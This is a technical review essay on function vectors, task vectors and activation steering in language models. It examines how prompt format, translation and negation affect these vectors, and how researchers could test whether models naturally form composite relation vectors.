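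$$\text{same format: } \frac{|f|^2}{|r|^2 + |f|^2}, \qquad \text{same relation: } \frac{|r|^2}{|r|^2 + |f|^2}$$

The two similarities add up to 1. If vectors from the same format have a similarity of 0.90, vectors for the same relation in different formats have a similarity of only 0.10, so they are nearly perpendicular. But they share an identical relation part, which has 32% of each vector's length. That could be enough to steer a model, especially because the researchers injected the vectors at 10 to 15 times their original strength.

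Another experiment in *Causality ≠ Invariance* replaced a head's output in a corrupted prompt with its average output from correct prompts in another format. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, multiple-choice averages from a single head raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23 in English open-ended prompts and 0.12 in French ones. Some of this gain may come from removing the head's misleading output. Open-ended averages raised the probability by at most 0.02 in multiple-choice prompts. The heads with the largest effects included one to four of the top five function-vector heads, depending on the formats, and none of the top five concept heads.

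The researchers argue that a relation represented independently of format should show up in the cosine similarity. However, a large component of the vectors that encodes format can hide it. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing relations, which is similar to mean-centring, would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

### Instructions and examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors from examples with function vectors from instructions. They had a large model write instructions for 50 tasks, such as "Map country names to their capitals", and used the five that worked best for each task. They replaced the instruction with random tokens, unrelated text or an instruction for another task, rather than shuffling examples, and then searched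 for the heads that restored the right answer.

The instruction vectors raise zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Of the 20 heads each method chose, only seven are the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and only four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Davidson and colleagues describe the mechanisms as different but partly overlapping. The overlap is still much larger than chance, since two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average.

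Davidson and colleagues also built hybrid vectors, choosing heads with one kind of prompt (instructions or examples) and taking those heads' average outputs from the other. All the hybrids did worse than the ordinary vectors. In most comparisons, accuracy fell less when the heads were chosen with instructions and the outputs came from examples than in the reverse case. The researchers infer that instructions rely on heads that also play a minor role with examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

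The effects of individual heads support this only in absolute terms. In the four Llama models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely, heads chosen with instructions raise the probability of the right answer by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in prompts with examples. Heads chosen with examples raise it by 0.1 to 0.3 points in prompts with instructions. Davidson and colleagues point out that the median head has a larger effect in prompts with instructions, so the difference doesn't arise because effects are generally larger in prompts with examples. But the top heads do have larger effects there. The heads chosen with examples have two to five times the effect in their own kind of prompt that the heads chosen with instructions have in theirs. Relative to the heads chosen for the same kind of prompt, the instruction heads achieve 16 to 25% of the effect in prompts with examples, and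 the example heads achieve 28 to 50% in prompts with instructions, so the asymmetry is reversed.

Injecting both vectors at the same layer worked better than injecting either alone, except in the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Injecting the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger injection. The two vectors may also contain complementary information. Two vectors for one relation can be added without obvious interference, which is encouraging for combining vectors.

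Instruction vectors work much better in models trained to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues took vectors from such models and injected them into the corresponding base models. This greatly improved accuracy in some model families but not in the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Where it worked, the base model could use a vector for the relation even though it did not form a good one from the instruction itself.

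### Translation into several languages

Changing the target language changes the relation, because "English to French" and "English to German" have different answers. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* that function vectors barely distinguish between target languages. They extracted vectors for translation into French, German and Spanish from three models with two to three billion parameters. They then injected each vector into zero-shot prompts with 120 English words and measured how high the correct translation in each of ten languages ranked among the possible next tokens.

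The vectors improved the average rank of translations in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "password", injecting the vector into Gemma-2-2B raised the probability of the first token of the Italian translation by 11 percentage points and of the Spanish translation by 3. Of the ten heads chosen for each direction of translation, eight were the same for every direction in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya. When Laiyk and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the residual stream, translations into other languages also ranked lower, while accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most 3 points.

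A translation that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th in the model's ranking counts as a large improvement, as the paper acknowledges, but the model would still never produce it. The vectors also favor English words close to the original, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", so part of the effect may be a general preference for words with a similar meaning. Injecting a vector for synonyms would test this, but the paper doesn't do so.

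Even so, the result may explain why function vectors for French often do poorly, as in some of Adler and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B. If the vector mostly represents "translate" and a zero-shot prompt contains nothing in French, the model would spread its probability over many languages. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports steering tests that support this explanation. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts made French translations almost as likely as vectors from French prompts did. Such a vector seems to encode a foreign language in general rather than a particular one.

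### Negation

Format also affects whether models understand negation. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) studied systematicity, the ability to apply knowledge to new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat". They tested two models, GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, on sentences from online reviews.

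One task was to find the negation word and another was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. For "I do not call customer service often", the model had to give the scope in one of four ways: copy the phrase, put brackets around it, name its last word, or mark each word with 0 or 1. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy varied greatly.

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
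|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope: copy | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Scope: brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Scope: last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Scope: 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted function vectors and task vectors and tested them on zero-shot prompts, counting only sentences that the model got right when the prompt included examples. For finding the negation word, the best vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For finding the scope of the negation, they reached between 0 and 50%, depending on the format, and task vectors generally did better than function vectors.

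The success with negation words is weaker evidence than it looks, because always answering "not" does at least as well as either model, even when the models get ten examples. A vector that only makes "not" more likely could score well. The results for scope are harder to dismiss, because the filtering removes sentences that the model can't solve from examples. Copying and bracketing require several words, which may be difficult to trigger with a vector, but giving the last word usually requires only one and also works poorly. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may also struggle to learn the concept of scope from examples. They found no vector for scope that works regardless of how the model has to express it.

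### Ordinary sentences and new templates

Against this evidence, Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often work in text that looks nothing like the prompts they came from. They injected GPT-J's vectors into ordinary sentences such as 'The word "limitless", means', which the model continued with "finite". They tested "opposite" and four of the other tasks in five sentences, and capitals in three. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over these sentences and the accuracy on zero-shot prompts in the original format.

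| Task | Original format, with vector | Sentences, without vector | Sentences, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 48.2% | 0.0–2.7% | 46.0–67.7% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 3.7–12.5% | 76.1–97.8% |
| Capital of a country | 83.2% | 3.9–23.2% | 56.7–72.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 0.0–0.3% | 19.0–51.2% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 0.0–0.7% | 16.1–67.2% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 0.0–0.3% | 36.0–82.9% |

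With the vector for opposites added, the model gave a correct opposite 52.7% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", a prompt for nearly the reverse relation. This is strong evidence that the vector can introduce the relation in a new setting. But the scoring is more lenient for sentences, since the answer can appear anywhere in the first five generated tokens (ten for capitals). The researchers also add the vector at each step. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the vectors work better in sentences than in the original format.

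Smaller changes of format noticeably reduced accuracy. Todd and colleagues tried 20 templates that changed only the labels and punctuation around the words, such as "Input:" and "Output:". Zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks varied widely and averaged 40.0%, compared with 57.5% for the original template. That is a relative drop of almost a third, although they call the two results similar.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports smaller losses in a larger test, with 12 tasks, eight templates per task and six models of seven to nine billion parameters. In the base version of Llama 3.1, moving vectors to another template lowered performance by less than 10 percentage points for opposites, plurals and past tenses, and by at most 17.6 points for any task that worked in the first place. But every template names its task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector only has to strengthen a relation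 that the prompt already specifies.

The same study found that the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors hardly predicts how well they transfer. Once the task is known, similarity explains at most 1.1% more of the variation in accuracy. So low similarity between vectors from different formats is not good evidence that they will fail outside their own format.

### Combining vectors from a single format

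If all the basis vectors come from prompts in one format, they share a component that reflects that format. When the weights add up to 1, this component stays at full strength however the relations are blended. This does no harm in a prompt of the same format, and it may help the model give the right kind of answer. Kang and colleagues tested their composites on word pairs, much like the data they used to build them, so their results don't show whether a vector built from "nose: scent" would work in a sentence or a multiple-choice question. Fine-tuning doesn't solve this problem, because its loss doesn't measure how well a vector works in a second format. The trained affine map can also produce weights that don't add up to 1, so it could improve accuracy just by making the format component stronger or weaker.

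Combining vectors from different prompt formats is riskier. An equal blend of a multiple-choice vector for causes and an open-ended vector for opposites would contain each format at half strength. The multiple-choice part might make the model output an opening bracket when the prompt requires a word.

Averaging each relation's vector over several prompt formats before combining the vectors would reduce the part that comes from the format. If the relation accounts for 10% of a vector's squared length, averaging over three formats raises its share to 25%, and averaging over ten raises it to just over half. This assumes that the format parts are perpendicular and that the relation part is the same in every format, which nobody has shown for function vectors.

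Concept vectors are another option, but only if the source pair stays in the prompt, because they can't introduce a relation on their own. *Causality ≠ Invariance* does not test summing concept vectors for different relations.

The translation vector, by contrast, seems to contain too little information about the target language. Adding the "English to French" vector to the "opposite" vector could make the model favor opposites in several languages, unless the prompt indicates French.

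## If a combined vector steers the model, does the model itself use such a vector?

Steering experiments measure what a model does after researchers add a vector to its activations, so they don't establish whether the model forms a similar vector when it completes "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?" without steering. This question matters if we want to use a composite vector's weights to explain how the model understands an analogy, but much less if we only want better answers.

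### Control, information and natural use

Suppose that $v$ is the composite built from "nose: scent". Three claims about it are easy to confuse:

1. Control: adding $v$ makes the model more likely to give the right answer.
2. Information: $v$ carries information about the relation between "nose" and "scent".
3. Natural use: the model computes $v$, or something close to it, and relies on it when it solves the analogy without any injection.

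Control needs the least evidence. Researchers inject $v$ into new prompts and check that it raises accuracy more than other vectors of the same length do. To show that $v$ carries information, they must be able to identify the relation from $v$. For example, activations from prompts with that relation might lie further along $v$ than activations from other prompts. Natural use needs evidence from runs without injection. Something like $v$ should appear in the activations, and removing it should make the model worse at the relation. Replacing it with the counterpart from another relation should make the model apply that other relation.

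Steering a model with a vector doesn't show that the model uses that vector itself. Gröger and colleagues' vector for an arbitrary table of words steered the model, but the model can't have been using it already, because it had never seen the table.

A vector can also carry information without giving control over the model's behavior. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents open gains and losses, such as a fall in the price of shares one still owns, and settled ones. They used 756 matched pairs of prompts and subtracted the average activation for one kind from the average for the other. The resulting direction also separated the two kinds in new prompts. People take different risks in the two situations, so Walsh and Barkett added the direction while the model chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in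 the bet was zero at every strength, and the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed toward "settled" or "open".

This null result may only mean that the injections were too weak to affect anything, including bets. Even when the model was asked directly whether the gain or loss was settled, steering with a similar direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%.

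### What steering can establish about causes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe these gaps with computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The lowest level, association, is about whether two things occur together. The middle level, intervention, is about whether changing one thing changes another. The highest level, the counterfactual, is about whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.

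Reading a relation off the model's activations gives an association, while steering is an intervention. Joshi and colleagues would call a successful steering vector a control handle. To call it a variable in the model's own computation, researchers would have to rule out that it mixes several concepts, that other vectors work equally well, and that it exploits a shortcut the model doesn't normally take. Joshi and colleagues also stress that a component can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, injecting an "opposite" vector may be enough to produce opposites even if the model usually produces them another way.

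They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim and consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for language models. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with a component removed. The hard part is deciding what to put in its place and what else to hold fixed, because different choices can give different answers.

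In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods support. The figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, which not every writer intends. Kang and colleagues use similar language, calling activation patching a mechanism for "encoding and manipulating relational knowledge", but their accuracy results support "manipulating" better than "encoding".

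### Why many vectors steer alike

If later layers ignore a direction $u$, then $v$ and $v + u$ steer alike, so no steering experiment can show which of them the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* turns this into a short proof. For a small injection of strength $\alpha$, the model's output scores (the numbers that it converts into word probabilities) change by about $\alpha J v$. Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations at the injection point. If $Ju = 0$, then

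$$J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv$$

The same holds for every multiple of $u$, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The paper's stated assumptions are mild. The layers must be differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts must be varied enough to bring out the trait in question, and steering must be able to affect the output. But the proof also requires an injection small enough for the linear approximation and a direction that has no effect on the output of later layers. Such a direction may not exist. $J$ has tens of thousands of rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns, so it may not map any direction exactly to zero. $J$ also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect after one prompt may affect the output after another. A more realistic claim is that later layers respond only weakly to many directions.

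The paper estimates how many dimensions are active by measuring how activations vary over 200 prompts. They varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. These counts imply that 93 to 99% of the dimensions are inactive, not the 86 to 94% that the paper reports. Later layers could still respond to a direction along which activations naturally vary little, and an injection might have a large effect precisely because it moves the activations somewhere unusual. Also, if each prompt contributed one activation, 200 prompts could not have revealed more than 200 active dimensions in any model.

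In the main experiment, the researchers added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, and had classifiers rate the resulting text. The ratings differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from -0.54 to 0.32. The effects could also be similar because neither vector changed the trait much.

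But the later layers do respond to the perpendicular directions. When the researchers made the perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, it moved the output scores 54 to 84% as far as the steering vector did in Llama, and 85 to 105% as far in Qwen. The researchers emphasize that these shifts are smaller than the difference between steering with $v$ and steering with a random vector. But that difference also includes the loss of $v$'s own effect, so it would be larger even if every direction mattered equally. If all the effects were equally large and unrelated, the ratio of the shift to that difference would be 0.71, and Qwen's ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73. In a separate test, the ratings for truthfulness and agreeableness also differed by a substantial amount, about 0.7 standard deviations.

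The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the proof does. Different vectors can affect one trait in much the same way while affecting the rest of the output differently. This is still a serious problem for interpreting relation vectors, because researchers usually score them on a single next word.

More varied tests can narrow the choice. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, two relation vectors with equal accuracy might have different effects on other prompts or on the probabilities of wrong answers.

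### Comparing injected and natural activations

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) begin with a case where they could show that the model itself uses the representation they edited. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a small system through a series of moves and write its state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they edited the activation within a 16-dimensional subspace to represent the opposite value, leaving the text unchanged. If the model computes from this activation, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

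It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which an edit that only favored one answer could not have caused. They repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and got 93% and 94%.

For the first version of the task, Shih and colleagues also built a function vector, which produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. Its cosine similarity to the successful edit was only 0.25, and 6 to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. They conclude that the function vector doesn't directly write to the same variable as the edit. But it was 2.2 times as long as the edit, so its component in the edit's direction was roughly half the edit's length. It may therefore have worked partly through the same variable.

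They then studied ordinary function vectors in two settings, chosen because steering worked well there: present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 64 new queries, they wrote one prompt with ten correct examples and another with the same examples shuffled. If steering recreates the model's natural state, copying the last token's state at the injection layer from the correct prompt into the shuffled one should work too. The function vector should also still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two states.

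The table gives the average effect of each change on the log-probability of the right answer, relative to a fixed wrong answer. A value of 1 is the effect of copying the correct prompt's state at every layer from the injection layer onward, which essentially copies its answer.

| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural state at the injection layer only | 0.01 | -0.02 |
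| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Add the function vector, scaled down to the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Add the natural difference, scaled up to the function vector | 0.61 | -0.10 |
| Add another task's function vector, same length | 0.67 | -0.03 |
| Add a random vector, same length | 0.18 | -0.32 |

Neither prediction held. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The direction mattered in Llama, because only the translation vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked as well as the one for the past tense, so good steering there is not even evidence that the vector carries information about the relation.

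But the choice of layer weakens the conclusion about natural states. The heads that supplied the vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but the researchers injected the vectors at layers 7 and 8. In a normal run, those heads have not yet run at that point, so the natural state can't contain what they add. It therefore isn't surprising that copying that state had no effect and that the natural difference was small. Hendel and colleagues' copied states worked well near the middle of the model, though in prompts without examples. The factors of 77 and 26 also include injection strengths of 15 and 10. At a strength of 1, the vectors would be about 5 and 3 times as long as the natural difference.

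Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model may form a task state at a later layer or spread it over several positions. Their result shows that an early injection can work without recreating the state the model normally has at that layer. Repeating the comparison just after the selected heads have run would better test whether function vectors resemble any state the model forms on its own.

In another experiment, they added a vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The model therefore doesn't seem to convert the vector quickly into another lasting form. Later layers apparently keep reading it from the residual stream, which would also explain why a vector injected after those layers has almost no effect.

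### Evidence that models form task encodings

There is also evidence that models form something like relation vectors. The parts of an extracted function vector come from the model's own processing of examples, and the search for influential heads shows that later layers can use these parts.

Fu and colleagues ran the same search with pictures. In their misleading prompts, the four examples show "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" once each, so that the prompt favors none of them.

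Such a search can reveal how a model performs a relation only if the model performs it. With four correct examples, OpenFlamingo named the right object in 9.7% of the artificial pictures, below the 20% expected from guessing, and Qwen3-VL did so in 26.8%. There was more to find in photographs with relations such as "holding" and "riding", where four examples raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 39.9% to 57.7%. Even when the model performs a relation well, restoring a head's output shows only that the output helps, not that it is necessary. Laiyk and colleagues came closer to testing whether a vector is necessary by removing a translation vector's direction from the residual stream, which lowered the ranking of correct translations.

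#### Small transformers trained from scratch

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for task vectors in small transformers that had never processed language. (This is a different team from Yang, Cho and colleagues, who trained vectors for Llama 3.1.) They trained a three-layer model on lists of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, where $w$ is a hidden vector of six numbers that changes from list to list. The model must infer $w$ from the examples, so $w$ is the task. They saved the model's state at an output token and copied it to a placeholder at the start of a new prompt that otherwise contained only an input.

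With the copied state, the model's mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing without information about $w$. Training had not rewarded the model for forming a state that works in another prompt, so this is good evidence that such encodings can arise as a by-product of learning from examples.

But task vectors did not always form. The researchers found none when they put an extra token between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. The encodings were clearest in models with three to five layers, and often faded as the number of examples grew. In ordinary eight-layer models, using a copied state worked hardly better than guessing, although the models still learned from examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that deeper models spread the information over several layers. When they added a term to the loss that rewarded a usable task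 vector, the eight-layer models formed one and learned from examples about as well as the ordinary ones.

A model can therefore perform a task from examples without having a compact vector for it. Even if GPT-J solves an analogy by itself, it may not represent the relation in a form that a researcher could extract as one vector.

#### Sparse features in task vectors

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, broke down task vectors using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Applying the autoencoder directly to a task vector gave many irrelevant features, partly because a task vector is an average of activations and doesn't look like any single one. So they tuned the feature weights to make the sum steer the model well, with a penalty that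 pushed most weights to zero. In the 18-layer model Gemma-1 2B, this removed about 70% of the features without weakening the steering.

Some of the remaining features are also active in ordinary text. One for opposites becomes active at "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. In prompts with examples, about 90% of the activity of such features falls on the arrows, where the model carries out the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. They also found task-detection features, which are active almost only on the answers in the examples and work best one layer earlier. Removing a task's detection feature made the matching execution feature less active for most tasks. This suggests that the model first detects the relation in the examples and then passes that information to the arrow where it carries out the task.

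They also removed the most important features for one task while the model processed prompts with examples, until it kept only 30% of its normal performance on that task. Performance on most other tasks fell much less, except on closely related ones such as other translation tasks. This is the best evidence of natural use in this research, because it shows that the model needs particular features to perform a task from an ordinary prompt.

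This evidence is limited because performance fell this far only after the researchers removed several hundred features, far more than the handful in a simplified task vector. They also studied the full mechanism in only one small model and left out its first ten layers. Because they fitted the decomposition to steer well, its success at steering shows only that it can control the model, though this objection doesn't apply to the features' activity in ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues also raise the concern that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so the features may be a convenient description rather than the units the model uses.

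### Does the model form the composite?

The case that the model itself uses composite vectors is much weaker than the case for extracted function vectors. Kang and colleagues trained the basis vectors and the affine map to produce the right answers, which doesn't test whether the result resembles anything the model computes. They also report no test of whether the model forms a composite vector when it solves an analogy unaided.

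The model certainly doesn't follow the same procedure. The procedure finds the weights by running 118 forward passes, each with a different injected vector, while the unmodified model processes the source pair and answers in a single pass. The model could still compute a similar sum in another way, for example if several attention heads each detected a familiar relation and added a matching vector to the residual stream.

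GPT-J solves more far analogies with composite vectors than alone. This is evidence that it doesn't form a working composite by itself for the additional problems, because if it did, it should have solved them without help. It may still use one for the analogies it solves unaided, so those are the ones to study.

The weights are no easier to interpret than the vector. If some combination of the basis vectors, $\sum_z c_z \mathbf{v}_z$, has no effect on later layers, then the weights $w_z + c_z$ work as well as $w_z$. Near-duplicates in the pool come close to this case, because moving weight from one past-tense vector to another may change very little. So a weight of 0.4 on "cause and effect" is not evidence that the model represents "nose: scent" as a partly causal relation.

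The most encouraging evidence that the model itself uses such sums comes from translation. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that several translation tasks share a general feature for translating and need a second feature to specify the language. The model may therefore build at least one family of relations from reusable parts. But most relations between words do not split as cleanly as "English to Spanish", which combines the act of translating with a language. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when steering vectors can be added as an open problem.

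### Tests of natural use

#### Compare the composite with the natural activation

For each analogy that the model solves unaided, researchers could run one prompt with the right source pair and another with a mismatched pair. The difference between the model's states at the last token of the two prompts is the natural counterpart of the combined vector. Researchers should then subtract the average over all analogies from both the combined vectors and the natural differences, so that shared information about format doesn't make them all look similar. If the model forms something like the combined vector, each combined vector should resemble the natural difference for its own analogy more than those for other analogies. With 40 analogies, random matching would be right one time in 40 on average.

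They could also check how much of the natural difference lies in the span of the basis vectors. In GPT-J, a random subspace of 118 dimensions contains about 2.9% of a vector's squared length on average. If the basis vectors captured hardly more than that, the model could not be forming a sum of them at that layer. The comparison should cover several layers, since Shih and colleagues' results show that a single early layer can be misleading.

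Low similarity between the composite and the natural difference would not rule out that the model uses such a vector, because two vectors can point in different directions and have the same effect. It would be fairer to inject each one and compare the resulting changes in later layers and in the probabilities of all possible next words.

#### Remove it during ordinary prompting

Let $\hat{v}$ be the part of the composite specific to one analogy, scaled to length 1. Researchers can remove it from a state $h$ with

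$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

They would do this while the model solves "furnace: coal :: stomach:" from the prompt alone, at layer 12 and every later layer, because later heads could otherwise write the same information back. Removing the composite for this analogy should reduce accuracy more than removing the composite for another analogy or a random direction. Setting the component to zero may produce an unusual activation, so they should also try replacing it with its average over other analogies.

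A clear drop in accuracy would be good evidence that the model relies on that direction. If accuracy didn't change, the model might not use the direction, or it might have other routes to the answer. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to remove hundreds of features, which suggests that such routes are common.

An exchange would be a more demanding test. Researchers could give the model "furnace: coal" as the source pair but replace the composite's component with the one from "blindness: sight". The model should then answer "poverty" with "money" and "deafness" with "hearing". The change must have the right consequences for whatever comes next, a standard that Shih and colleagues' edited bit met.

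#### Fix the predictions in advance

All of these tests involve choices of layer, strength, prompts and controls, and trying enough combinations will eventually produce a positive result. Shan (2026) shows how to limit this problem in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*. Shan tests whether the difference between two operations carries over from one sequence to another in Qwen2.5-7B. For example, Shan takes the model's state when asked for the number before 3 and subtracts its state when asked for the number after 3. Adding this difference to the model's state when asked for the letter after "i" should move the answer from "j" toward "h".

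Shan fixed 36 candidates in advance, each combining a prompt wording, two sequences and a change of operation, along with the controls and the criteria for success. Shan did not analyze the confirmation data until the choice of layers and the first results were final. Five candidates passed the first round and three passed the second, but only one passed both. Without the requirement to pass both rounds, a researcher could have reported any of the seven that passed at least once. The number is low partly because the model could do the tasks reliably enough to test only 12 candidates in the first round and six in the second.

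For the candidate that passed both rounds, the added difference closed 55% of the gap between the two answers. A vector for the wrong operation closed 29%, and random vectors of the same length closed about 3%. About half of the effect therefore isn't specific to the operation, which a comparison with random vectors alone would not have shown. Shan kept the plan in a private record instead of a public registry, so outsiders have to trust that it didn't change. The study also covers only one model.

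In a similar plan for composites, researchers would specify the analogies, the layers, the formula for the weights and the drop in accuracy that counts as natural use before running the removal test. The test would also need more problems than Green and colleagues' 40 far analogies, of which GPT-J solves only 17 unaided. BATS has enough analogies, but many of its relations already have their own vector in the pool, so researchers would first have to take those vectors out of the pool.
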